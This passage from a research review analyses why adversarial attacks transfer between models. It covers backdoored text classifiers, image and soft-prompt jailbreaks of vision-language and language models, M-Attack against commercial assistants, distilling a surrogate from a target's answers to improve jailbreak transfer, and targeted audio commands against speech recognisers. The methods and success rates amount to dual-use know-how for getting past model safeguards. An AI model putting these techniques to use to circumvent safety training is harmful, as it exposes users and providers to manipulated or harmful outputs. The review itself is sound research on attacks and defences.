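On IMDB, the backdoor worked against RoBERTa 5% of the time when an LSTM had chosen the texts, compared with 86% to 91% when a transformer had. Results on SST2, a set of shorter film reviews, were mixed. Against BERT, the backdoor worked 81% of the time with texts chosen by an LSTM and 74% with texts chosen by BERT itself. Against RoBERTa, the success rate with the LSTM's texts was 0%, possibly because some of the study's RoBERTa models failed to train properly. The LSTM was also small, with 32 hidden units, and less accurate than the transformers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

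What transfers in a backdoor attack of this kind is a judgement about which texts are hard to classify. An adversarial example requires two models to respond in the same way to an altered text, which is a different kind of similarity. Yuan and colleagues provide direct evidence on that, from the greedy attack on AG News:

| Surrogate | LSTM target | CNN target | BERT-family target |
|---|---|---|---|
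| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Transformer surrogates were about twice as good as LSTMs against transformer targets, but an LSTM was the better surrogate against another LSTM. A transformer is the better choice for an attacker who doesn't know the target, because it did about as well as a CNN against LSTMs and about as well as an LSTM against CNNs. Yuan and colleagues suggest that transformers are harder to fool because they rely on more of the words, while other models rely on a few keywords. But the transformers also had different tokenisation and far more pretraining, so this table can't show which of these differences is responsible either.

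Attacks crafted on LSTMs can transfer to transformers. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), trigger phrases crafted on an LSTM reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14% to 51%. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) reports significant transfer between BERT and an LSTM in both directions on three datasets.

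### Training the surrogate differently

A literature search found no test of early stopping, SWA, LGV or SAM surrogates on text classifiers. Yuan and colleagues varied the random starting weights but trained every model with the same standard loss on the standard training data. Related work may exist under other names, since *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) cites proposals to improve surrogates' loss functions and to refine surrogates after training.

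The argument for varied weights also applies fairly well to text. The swap score is linear in the gradient, so averaging scores over many saved models gives the same result as averaging their gradients. Attacks that use only output probabilities can average the probabilities instead, as Yuan and colleagues did with separate models. Models saved during a high-learning-rate phase, as in Gubri and colleagues' LGV, could therefore serve as surrogates for either kind of attack.

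But all of those surrogates would share one tokenisation and one architecture, the two factors that mattered most in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. I expect LGV to help mainly against targets that match the surrogate in both. Such targets may be common, since many text classifiers are fine-tuned versions of BERT or its relatives.

The original recipes are hard to apply to fine-tuning. Kirci and Gursoy fine-tuned their transformers for only two epochs, so early stopping would mean choosing a batch rather than an epoch. They used a learning rate of 0.00005, and an attacker would need to find out how far that rate can rise before the model loses what it learned in pretraining. The character-level classifier in *HotFlip* might be a better place to start, since Ebrahimi and colleagues trained it with plain SGD for up to 25 epochs.

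Flatness within a small ball around an embedding may not extend to the nearest real word. The argument from flatness therefore needs new evidence about how the loss behaves over the whole distance between words.

In the earlier illustration, both swaps move the embedding by a squared distance of 2, so if the surrogate's loss has smoothness constant $\beta$, each score can be wrong by as much as $\beta$. Swap A is certain to raise the surrogate's loss more than B if $\beta = 0.4$, but B could raise it more if $\beta = 1$. A smoother surrogate would make these scores more accurate, but an attacker can get the same benefit by running the best few candidates through the surrogate. Flatness would then help only if a swap's effect on a flatter surrogate were also closer to its effect on other models, and nobody seems to have measured this for SAM on text.

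Ebrahimi and colleagues' defence experiment suggests that robustness to small continuous changes carries over only partly to character changes. Their direct attack succeeded 98.2% of the time against an ordinary classifier. Training on adversarial noise added to the character embeddings reduced this to 87.4%, while training on real character swaps reduced it to 69.3%. Changing a single character often moved a word's internal representation a long way. For example, "pas!t" was closest to "pasturing" and "pasture". Either kind of training could also be applied to a surrogate, as a text version of slight adversarial training, but the experiment tested only defence.

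SEP-Attack includes a small test of flatness in the input. In step 4, it replaces some of the changed words in each candidate with close synonyms and favours candidates that still fool the surrogates after these swaps. The idea comes from work on image attacks such as *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which supports it with experiments but no theory. On text, the test raised the rate against BERT by 0.4 points on AG News, or about two texts, and made no difference on Yelp.

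At the chosen setting, an AG News text of average length has only one such neighbour, which is a very small sample of its surroundings. Larger neighbourhoods didn't help either, and the rate on AG News stayed between 58.2% and 58.8% at every size tested. This is weak evidence against flatness itself, because the step only reorders candidates the attack has already produced, and ten of them are tried.

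## Language models and vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and text as input and replies in text. The first large test of transfer between these models found them harder to attack through a surrogate than text classifiers, even though a picture, unlike a word, can be changed by any small amount. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images to make open vision-language models comply with harmful requests they were trained to refuse. Across more than 40 models, every image worked on the models it was optimised on, but almost none worked on any other model.

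This was surprising because adversarial images transfer between classifiers, and text that gets past one language model's safeguards often works on another. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for all three cases in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that attacks on the input that models share can transfer, while attacks on a model's internal representations can transfer only if the two models' representations happen to align. In their view, a picture acts like a change to the model's internal representations, even though it enters the model as input.

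### The rotation argument

Gupta and colleagues split a network into a representation map $\phi$, which turns the input into $H$ internal numbers, and a set of output weights $w$, so that $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$. A data-space attack changes the input, while a representation-space attack adds a vector directly to the internal numbers:

$$f_{\mathrm{data}}(x) = w\cdot\phi(x+\delta), \qquad f_{\mathrm{repr}}(x) = w\cdot(\phi(x)+\delta).$$

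An attack is a data-space attack if the attacker changes the input, whatever the loss measures. Dispersion reduction is therefore a data-space attack, because it disturbs a classifier's middle layer by altering pixels.

Now take a second network with $\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $\tilde w = Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix such as a rotation. The argument has four steps:

1. The two networks give the same output for every input, because $\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x) = w^\top Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$.
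2. An altered input is still an input, so a data-space attack has exactly the same effect on both.
3. Adding $\delta$ to the internal numbers changes the first network's output by $w\cdot\delta$ but the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$.
4. These two changes are generally different, so a direction that does damage in one network may do nothing in the other.

For example, let $w = (3, 4)$ and let $Q$ be a quarter turn, which gives the second network the weights (4, −3). If an input has the representation (1, 2) in the first network, it has (2, −1) in the second, and both output 11. The most damaging step of length 1 in the first network is (0.6, 0.8), which changes its output by 5. The same step changes the second network's output by 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. If $Q$ were a half turn, the change would be −5.

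If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection, the share $R$ of the damage that carries over behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector in $H$ dimensions. It is as likely to be negative as positive, and

$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}, \qquad \Pr(|R|\ge t) \le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{H-1}{2}t^2\Big).$$

In a language model with 4,096 internal dimensions, a common size, about 1.2% of the damage transfers on average, and the chance that a tenth or more transfers is below three in a billion. By the formulas of Gupta and colleagues, the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, $H$, but the typical size of the transferred harm falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{H}$. Their description of the size as falling exponentially is therefore inconsistent with their formulas.

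The share $R$ is the usual gradient alignment, computed on internal coordinates instead of on the input. The argument adds a reason why two networks can have perfect gradient alignment on the input but almost none on internal coordinates.

The two networks are the same function by construction, so perfect transfer in data space is an assumption here rather than a finding. The random rotation is also an idealisation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Many layers apply a function to each unit separately, such as setting negative values to zero. An arbitrary rotation of such a layer would change what the network computes, while reordering its units would not. But reordering doesn't alter a perturbation that raises every unit equally, so some representation-space attacks could transfer between networks that differ only in the order of their units.

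### The argument tested on classifiers and language models

For the image experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks, differing only in random seed, to about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. They optimised it against one, three, five or seven of the networks, and added it either to the pixels or to the output of one of four internal layers.

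Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Perturbations of the internal layers worked on the attacked networks but mostly failed on the others, though those at the earliest layer transferred somewhat. Attacking more networks or allowing larger changes didn't help.

The contrast is clear, but the perturbation radii ranged from 0.25 to 1. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the smallest radius is about four times the usual 16/255, and the largest allows any image. A perturbation that large can draw the chosen class onto the picture, where any competent classifier would recognise it. The experiment therefore supports the claim about internal layers better than it measures how well small input changes transfer.

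In language models, the representation-space attack used soft prompts, learned vectors fed directly into the model alongside the vectors for real words. Gupta and colleagues compared eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, grouped by internal dimension (2,048, 4,096 or 5,120), and attacked each model five times. The soft prompts got past the attacked model's safeguards on some runs but not all, and were overwhelmingly ineffective on other models. For comparison with data-space attacks, the paper cites an earlier study in which adversarial text from an open model raised a score for harmful answers by about 24% on four commercial models.

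Adversarial soft prompts transferred between versions of the same model. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved it every 200 steps up to step 800, which gave 13 models including the original. Soft prompts made to attack one of these models consistently worked on others, often as well as on the model they were made for.

They explain this with two measures of similarity. The average cosine compares the two models' internal vectors for the same text. It exceeded 0.9 for every pair of fine-tuned relatives and stayed below 0.05 for independently developed models. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among texts within each model:

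$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{Tr}(LL)}}, \qquad K = AA^\top,\; L = BB^\top,$$

where the rows of $A$ and $B$ are the two models' vectors for 100 texts. It exceeded 0.99 for the relatives and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models.

These measures respond differently to rotation, which matters for the theory. If one model's vectors are a rotation of the other's, $B = AQ$, then $L = AQQ^\top A^\top = K$ and CKA is exactly 1, even when the rotation is large enough to bring the average cosine close to zero. Independent models with a CKA of 0.99 and almost no cosine similarity therefore fit the rotation argument, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The printed formula omits CKA's centring step, so models score close to 1 whenever all of their vectors share one large component.

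The related models also share nearly everything else, including most of what they learned, so their results can't isolate the role of geometry. The paper doesn't report a sharper test, which would be to estimate the rotation between two independent models and apply it to the soft prompt. If a rotation is the main difference between the models, the rotated prompt should transfer.

### Does a picture act like an internal perturbation?

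Both studies used a suite of vision-language models in which an image passes through three parts. An image encoder turns the image into a set of vectors. A small network called the projector, or adapter, converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the text. The encoder and language model are already pretrained, while the projector starts from random weights.

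Text works differently because every language model can receive the same words and look up its own vectors for them. Gupta and colleagues tested text attacks on 16 adapter models from this suite, optimising each attack on two models and trying it on the other 14. The same attack could have a 100% success rate on one target and 0% on another. Attacks tended to work better on models with the same language backbone, the ready-made language model at the core, and the choice of image encoder made little difference.

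The researchers supplied no images, so the image encoder could hardly have mattered. The experiment in effect tested 16 language models, several of them fine-tuned from the same original model. It shows that text attacks can transfer among these models, but not that text attacks transfer and image attacks fail to under otherwise equal conditions.

The mathematics also doesn't establish that images act like internal perturbations. Models share pixels as input, so by step 2 of the argument, two models that computed the same function of image and text would be equally vulnerable to any altered image. The transfer failures that Schaeffer and colleagues found must therefore mean that the models compute different functions, at least on optimised images. This is plausible, since the models only have to agree on ordinary images, and an optimised image can make the projector produce vectors unlike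 any that occurred in training.

Better evidence for the claim comes from pairs of models that differ in one respect. Schaeffer and colleagues scored each model's replies for how harmful and useful they were, and an attack typically raised this score to about 87.5% on the attacked model. They then tried the same image on close relatives:

- Three models had the same starting weights, including those of the projector, but trained on additional data. The image raised their scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.
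- One target was the attacked model itself after three epochs of training instead of one. It scored about 40%, against roughly 30% without an attack.
- Another had the same starting weights, but its projector trained alone before the language model joined in. The image had no effect on it.

All of these models had the same encoder, because training changed only the projector and the language model. The encoder therefore turned the altered image into the same vectors in every model, so whatever blocked the attack came after the encoder, as Gupta and colleagues propose.

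To find where transfer fails, they compared the models' internal vectors on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. No two models had similar vectors just after the projector, but models with the same language backbone had very similar vectors in the last layer of the language model. They then bypassed the encoder and projector and directly optimised the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks transferred, which they take as a sign that the projector stops ordinary adversarial images from transferring.

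This result supports their conclusion but complicates the explanation. The attack succeeded at the point where the models' representations were least alike, so transfer can't require similarity there. The rotation argument suggests that transfer instead requires the rest of each network to respond similarly to the same vectors. The damage depends on $w$ and $\tilde w$, which describe that response, and not on which vectors the earlier part produces. Two copies of one language model respond in much the same way to the same vectors even if their projectors never produce the same ones. An attack that enters after the projector needs only that common response, whereas an image must also pass through a different projector in each model.

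The projector can't be the only obstacle. Rando and colleagues, cited by Gupta and colleagues, found that adversarial images also transferred poorly between early-fusion models, which process pictures and words together from the start and have no projector. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the internal representations of pictures differ between these models too, but they didn't measure them.

### Changing what commercial models see

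Image attacks do transfer to commercial models when the aim is to make a model misdescribe a picture. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, used three surrogates from the CLIP family. CLIP encoders train on pictures with captions and learn to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The attack, called M-Attack, needs a second picture that shows what the target should report. It alters the first picture to maximise

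$$\cos\big(f(\text{crop of altered picture}),\; f(\text{crop of desired picture})\big),$$

averaged over the surrogates $f$. It takes a new random crop at every step and otherwise follows the usual gradient-sign loop for 300 steps. Random cropping is an input-space technique, and it proved essential. Matching the whole pictures brought them closest together according to the surrogates but transferred worst.

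To measure success, Li and colleagues had the target describe both pictures and asked another language model to rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.3 counted. These are the results for 100 pictures:

| Target | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 5% | 29% |

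The threshold of 0.3 is lenient, since the rating model's instructions define scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as meaning that the texts are related and share a general theme. In a larger run with 1,000 pictures at 16/255, the attack succeeded on GPT-4o 86.8% of the time at this threshold, but only 39.9% at 0.7 and 5.6% at 0.9. The attack usually changes the subject that the model reports, but only occasionally makes the model closely reproduce the desired description.

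Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, improved the attack and tested it on newer models. They noticed that two crops of the same picture could share most of their pixels and still give almost perpendicular gradients. In a ViT, even a slight shift of the crop changes the contents of every patch. A ResNet-50's gradients stayed much more consistent. Their version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients over ten crops per step, adds pictures similar to the desired one as further goals, and uses four CLIP encoders with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. At 16/255, it achieved these rates:

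| Target | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2 with two more surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 99% |

The two extra surrogates are DINOv2, an encoder that trained on pictures without captions, and a small vision-language model.

At a radius of 8/255, the new attack fooled the three tested GPT-6 models 44% to 51% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the original. At 4/255, no attack fooled them more than 20% of the time. Newer models aren't always harder to fool, since M-Attack did much worse on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-4o but much better on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, the two studies used different judges, and the newer one's judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the targets.

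With only 100 pictures, a rate of 60% has a standard error of about five points. The published results for what appears to be one configuration of M-Attack-V2 range from 60% to 69% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 76% on a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna. Zhao and colleagues report that 100 steps of the new attack beat 500 steps of the old one, but the new attack uses ten crops per step, so it processes 1,000 crops to the old attack's 500, which matters when comparing how much compute they use.

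*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that attacks computed on an open encoder are less effective against commercial models than against open ones, and attributes this to a larger gap between surrogate and target. Its tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 therefore combined several surrogates with random changes to the input.

### Whether alignment between encoders explains the difference

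If representations must line up for an image attack to transfer, the success of M-Attack suggests that commercial encoders line up with CLIP. This doesn't follow, because the attack never needs shared coordinates. Rotating every vector that an encoder produces leaves the cosine between any two of them unchanged:

$$\cos\big(Qf(x),\,Qf(x')\big) = \cos\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big).$$

Two encoders that differ by a rotation therefore give the same loss and the same pixel gradients, so M-Attack produces the same picture with either. For the attack to transfer, the same pictures must be similar to each other under both encoders. CKA measures something close to this, but the average cosine doesn't.

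"Geometric alignment" thus covers two conditions. A soft prompt transfers only if the target model responds to the same internal directions as the surrogate. Transferring an image altered to imitate another image requires only that the two models' encoders represent similar relations among images, a weaker condition that separately trained encoders are more likely to meet.

Zhao and colleagues tested transfer between open encoders on 1,000 pictures. The scores below measure how similar the altered picture is to the desired one in the target encoder. They can be compared only within a column, because the typical similarity between unrelated pictures can vary considerably from one encoder to another. The number after each CLIP model is its patch size in pixels.

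| Surrogate | CLIP-B/16 as target | CLIP-B/32 (trained on LAION) as target | DINOv2-Large as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| CLIP-B/32 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| DINOv2-Small | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Adversarial examples made with other DINOv2 encoders fooled DINOv2-Large much more effectively than those made with CLIP, so shared training clearly matters for this target. Patch size also seems to matter. Against the LAION version of CLIP-B/32, a CLIP surrogate with the same patch size scored 0.49 despite being trained on different data, while CLIP-L/14 did no better than DINOv2.

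Against commercial models, the type of training mattered less than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues attacked three of them with pairs of surrogates:

| Pair of surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, two sizes | 91% | 81% | 5% |
| CLIP, patch size 14 | 94% | 92% | 6% |
| CLIP, patch size 16 | 96% | 91% | 16% |
| CLIP, patch size 32 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

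Adversarial images made with encoders that had never trained on captions fooled GPT-4o almost as often as those made with the best CLIP pair, so the attack does not require GPT-4o to process images in a way that especially resembles CLIP. Claude 3.7 was vulnerable almost exclusively to images made with large-patch surrogates, a pattern that a shared training objective does not explain. Either differences in how the companies resize images or differences in how finely their encoders divide them could produce it.

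Nobody outside these companies can measure how similar their encoders are to CLIP, so alignment remains a conjecture for the commercial targets. Zhao and colleagues measured transfer among open encoders but didn't measure similarity independently, with CKA or any other method. Doing so would be straightforward, and would show whether similarity can predict transfer or whether encoders are called similar only because attacks transfer between them. Attacks transferred poorly between the encoders Pulfer and colleagues tested, which suggests a limit, although their attack made smaller changes and had no second image to imitate.

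Alignment between encoders also can't explain why these results differ from those of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose surrogates and targets sometimes shared an encoder. The aim of the attack is a more likely cause. To make a model report a dog instead of a car, the attacker only has to make the encoder produce the vectors of a dog, which every working projector and language model can handle because dogs were in the training data. To override a model's safeguards, the attacker needs vectors that trigger an unusual response in one language model, and training on ordinary pictures hasn't taught other models to respond the same way.

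The two kinds of study differ in other ways. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one image that worked for many different requests, while M-Attack makes a new adversarial image for each picture. Gupta and colleagues list this difference as one of several possible reasons why some image attacks transfer, but don't claim to know which is decisive. Testing both aims on the same models, with the same radius and one image per request, would settle much of the question.

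### Fine-tuning on the target's harmless answers

If similarity helps transfer, an attacker could train the surrogate to resemble the target. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this on language models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They took three surrogate-target pairs, each with models from two different families, and fine-tuned each surrogate for one epoch on its target's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, a form of distillation.

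They measured similarity by taking 10,000 harmless prompts and finding, for each prompt, the 100 others that a model represents most similarly. If $G$ and $G'$ are the two models' lists of neighbouring pairs, then

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}.$$

Rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so this also measures relations between points rather than shared coordinates. That suits text attacks, because both models receive the same words.

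Fine-tuning raised the similarity in all three pairs. The largest gain came from training Qwen-2.5 14B on answers from Gemma-2 27B, which raised similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. These two models shared about 44 of 100 neighbours before fine-tuning and 59 afterwards. The other pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. In every pair, attacks against the models' safeguards also transferred better from the fine-tuned surrogate than from the original, although the fine-tuning data included none of the target's answers to harmful requests.

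Angell and colleagues conclude that the added similarity caused the improvement. The timing matches only roughly, since similarity jumped early in the epoch and then levelled off, while transfer changed in a different pattern. They suggest the mismatch arises because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. A useful control would be a surrogate fine-tuned for equally long on another model's answers, which would separate the effect of resembling the target from the effect of more training.

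This is one of the few direct tests outside image classification of whether changing a surrogate's training improves transfer, and in this case it did. The training procedure is ordinary fine-tuning, but the technique isn't SGD-only because the data are the target's own outputs, which an attacker who can't query the target doesn't have. It resembles the image methods that fine-tune a surrogate towards a witness network, except that here the witness is the target itself.

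### Weights from one training run

None of these studies tested surrogates made with early stopping, SWA, LGV or SAM. The closest experiment to LGV is by Schaeffer and colleagues, who attacked several similar vision-language models at once. Their nine models were a base model, four later checkpoints from its training, three versions with extra training data, and one version whose projector was first trained alone. They held one out as the target and optimised images on one, two or all eight of the others.

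Transfer improved with each increase in the number of surrogates and came close to the maximum with eight. The exception was the model with the separately trained projector, against which the attack failed even with all eight. Using several sets of weights from one training path, together with some close variants, can therefore make an image attack on a vision-language model transfer, while an attack using a single set of weights transfers poorly.

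LGV's variants also helped against networks that had trained independently. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, an ensemble helped only when the target had nearly the same training history as its members. Attacks on three more varied ensembles of eight models each didn't transfer to any model outside the ensemble. An attacker would need access to the target's starting weights to benefit, which is unrealistic for a commercial model. Schaeffer and colleagues' checkpoints came from ordinary training, without LGV's high constant learning rate, so a wider spread of weights might still improve transfer.

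Flatness has been partly tested in SSA-CWA, an earlier attack on commercial models. SSA-CWA applies the idea behind SAM to the adversarial image instead of the surrogate's training, looking for a region that is flat for several surrogates at once. In Li and colleagues' comparison at 16/255, it fooled GPT-4o 9% of the time, against 95% for M-Attack. The attacks used different surrogates, so this doesn't show that flatness is useless, but M-Attack's random crops and good choice of encoders evidently achieved far more.

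CLIP encoders would be the natural place to test surrogate training because they take pixels, their weights are public, and M-Attack already provides a strong attack to hold fixed. An attacker could apply LGV to one CLIP encoder and compare the resulting models with the same number of separately trained encoders. The ensemble results suggest that such a surrogate might fall short because a single training run can't vary an encoder's patch size. When Li and colleagues removed the encoder with the smallest patches, the rate on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 66%, and removing the one with the largest patches cut the rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 26% to 3%. That comparison used a slightly different step size from the main results.

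## Speech recognition

Speech recognition has produced the clearest failure of transfer, even though its inputs, like those of image classifiers, can be changed by any small amount. In one large test, adversarial recordings made on one recogniser never worked on another that differed only in its random seed. Those attacks were all targeted, however, and some newer recognisers are much easier to attack.

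### From waveform to transcript

A recording is a list of sound-pressure measurements, often 16,000 per second. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, describe how a typical recogniser turns it into text:

1. Filter out high frequencies and cut the recording into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds.
2. Reduce each frame to a short list of features. The most common are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which summarise the frame's energy at different frequencies on a scale that imitates human hearing.
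3. Run the features through a neural network, which gives each frame a probability for every character and for a blank. DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, uses a recurrent network for this.
4. Decode these probabilities by searching for the most likely text. Decoding merges repeated characters and drops blanks, so "ll-o-cckk" becomes "lock".

Many recognisers train with a loss called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). It adds up the probabilities of all the frame-by-frame paths $\pi$ that decode to the text $y$:

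$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{\pi\to y}\;\prod_t p_t(\pi_t\mid x).$$

Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each the model assigns "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. The most likely single path is two blanks, at 0.36. But three paths decode to "a", and their probabilities add up to 0.64, so the most likely transcript is "a".

A targeted attack has to make one chosen text more likely than every other text, while an untargeted attack only has to cause errors in the transcript. With a vocabulary of 170,000 words, there are about $10^{26}$ possible five-word texts, compared with a thousand labels on ImageNet. To transfer, a targeted attack must also make the other model output every word of the chosen text. If each word transferred independently 80% of the time, a five-word command would transfer 33% of the time and a 15-word sentence 3.5%.

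The usual score is the word error rate (WER), the number of inserted, deleted and replaced words divided by the length of the reference text. It can exceed 100% if the recogniser inserts many words. An untargeted attack succeeds if the WER measured against the true transcript is high, whereas a targeted attack succeeds if the WER measured against the attacker's text is low.

Researchers often measure the loudness of the perturbation by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

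$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}.$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, the recording has a thousand times the power of the perturbation, and at 10 dB it has ten times. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) treat perturbations at 30 to 40 dB as roughly imperceptible and those at 20 dB as about the loudest acceptable noise.

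### Identical training, no transfer

Abdullah and colleagues trained nine DeepSpeech models on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. The models had the same design, data and settings, and differed only in their random seed. The researchers picked 98 recordings that every model transcribed correctly and attacked them with 11 target phrases, such as "open the door" and "turn off all the cameras". The attack looks for a small perturbation that makes the surrogate output the target text $y_t$:

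$$\min_\delta\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y_t\big)+c\,\|\delta\|.$$

This produced 17,243 adversarial recordings, some with faint perturbations and others with louder ones that the surrogate transcribed with high confidence. None made another model output the target phrase or even rank it among its ten most likely transcripts.

The attacks also failed on models trained with the same seed. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to small random variations in how graphics processors run the training, which gave the models different decision boundaries. They repeated the experiment with PGD and about 240,000 recordings (their text says 250,000), and again none transferred.

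These recordings aren't independent trials, because they cover only 1,078 combinations of 98 recordings and 11 phrases. But if even 1% of the combinations had transferred, there would have been about ten successes. The result also casts doubt on Gubri's surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis, since two training runs with the same recipe should have very similar loss surfaces.

Some attacks did transfer when the target text was close to the correct transcript. For "Mary had a little lamb", the surrogate's second most likely transcript might be "Mary belittled a lamb". Attacks aimed at the second most likely transcript transferred 6.5% of the time with faint perturbations and 40% with louder ones. For the third most likely transcript, the rates were 3% and 31%. The models therefore share some weaknesses, but not enough for an attack targeting an unrelated command to transfer between them.

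Transfer can also be weak between different architectures. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) reports limited transfer between DeepSpeech and a transformer recogniser.

### Which parts of the recogniser block transfer

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the cause of limited transfer by changing one part of a recogniser at a time. On DeepSpeech, the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they built a much smaller recogniser for one-second recordings of the digits one to nine. It used a simple recurrent network and had about 250,000 weights.

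They trained five copies with identical settings, including the seed, and attacked each one with every wrong digit as a target. The attack penalised large perturbations but had no fixed limit on their size. The targeted transfer rate was 42%, and they then made these changes:

| Change to the small recogniser | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of sound | 19% |
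| Trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| A convolutional layer instead of the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a character sequence | 99% |
| 30 words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Sequences of four digits instead of one | 4% |

Having models output a single label almost removed the obstacle to transfer, even though the input was still audio. This is the best evidence that the difficulty comes largely from having to produce a transcript.

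Transfer rates fall with sequence length roughly as they would if each word transferred independently. A rate of 42% per word gives $0.42^4$, or 3.1%, for four words, close to the measured 4%. Length alone can't explain the DeepSpeech result. The same calculation gives 7% for a three-word phrase, but none of the 2,253 recordings that targeted "open the door" transferred.

Vocabulary size probably matters too, since the rate fell by more than half with 30 words. Real recognisers have far larger vocabularies. In the 30-word test, the five models also agreed with each other less often on clean recordings (87% of the time, compared with 92%), but Abdullah and colleagues consider this difference too small to explain the whole drop.

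Recurrence had a large effect on transfer in the small model, but full-size recognisers without it still showed no transfer. In the appendix, the researchers trained several copies of wav2letter, a convolutional recogniser, on LibriSpeech, and none of the adversarial recordings transferred between them. They attribute this to the size of the model and the complexity of its output. The small experiment therefore identifies factors that can reduce transfer, but it doesn't show how much each one matters in a full-size system.

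The result for images is weak evidence about images in general because the researchers converted the pictures to fit the speech recogniser. They flattened each picture into a single line of pixels, which separates vertical neighbours, and then computed MFCCs from that line. When they instead trained an ordinary small CNN on MNIST, targeted attacks transferred 100% of the time.

### Were the attacks overfitted?

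Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that the attacks failed to transfer because they had overfitted to DeepSpeech and contained only weak features of the target phrases. They dispute the claim that an inherent property of speech recognisers causes the failure.

They used the same basic attack on an early version of DeepSpeech, but made the perturbation more robust with a noise model and limited it to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 Hz. For each of ten commands, they started from a two-second clip of a song and saved the result every ten steps, up to 150 recordings in all. Five commands transferred. These are the shares of the recordings that had fooled the surrogate and also worked on other systems:

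| Command | Next version of DeepSpeech | Microsoft's programming interface | Microsoft's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my car | 140 of 141 | 120 of 141 | 90 of 141 |
| How is the weather | 13 of 78 | 75 of 78 | 71 of 78 |
| Open the front door | 10 of 59 | 13 of 59 | 11 of 59 |
| Open the website | 0 of 69 | 30 of 69 | 3 of 69 |
| Turn off the light | 0 of 92 | 87 of 92 | 69 of 92 |

A second test used attacks made on Kaldi, an older open-source recogniser, with a method that uses momentum and a local approximation of the target. Two commands, "open YouTube" and "navigate to my house", worked on both Google's and Microsoft's services.

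These successes show that gradient-based attacks can transfer to commercial recognisers, but the conditions were easier than in the failed experiment. An attack counted as successful if the command appeared among DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcripts or the five most likely from Microsoft's API. This looser criterion alone doesn't explain the difference, because the failed attacks had missed the top ten as well. The perturbations were also much louder. The SNR was about 4 to 12 dB, so they had between a sixteenth and two fifths of the song's power.

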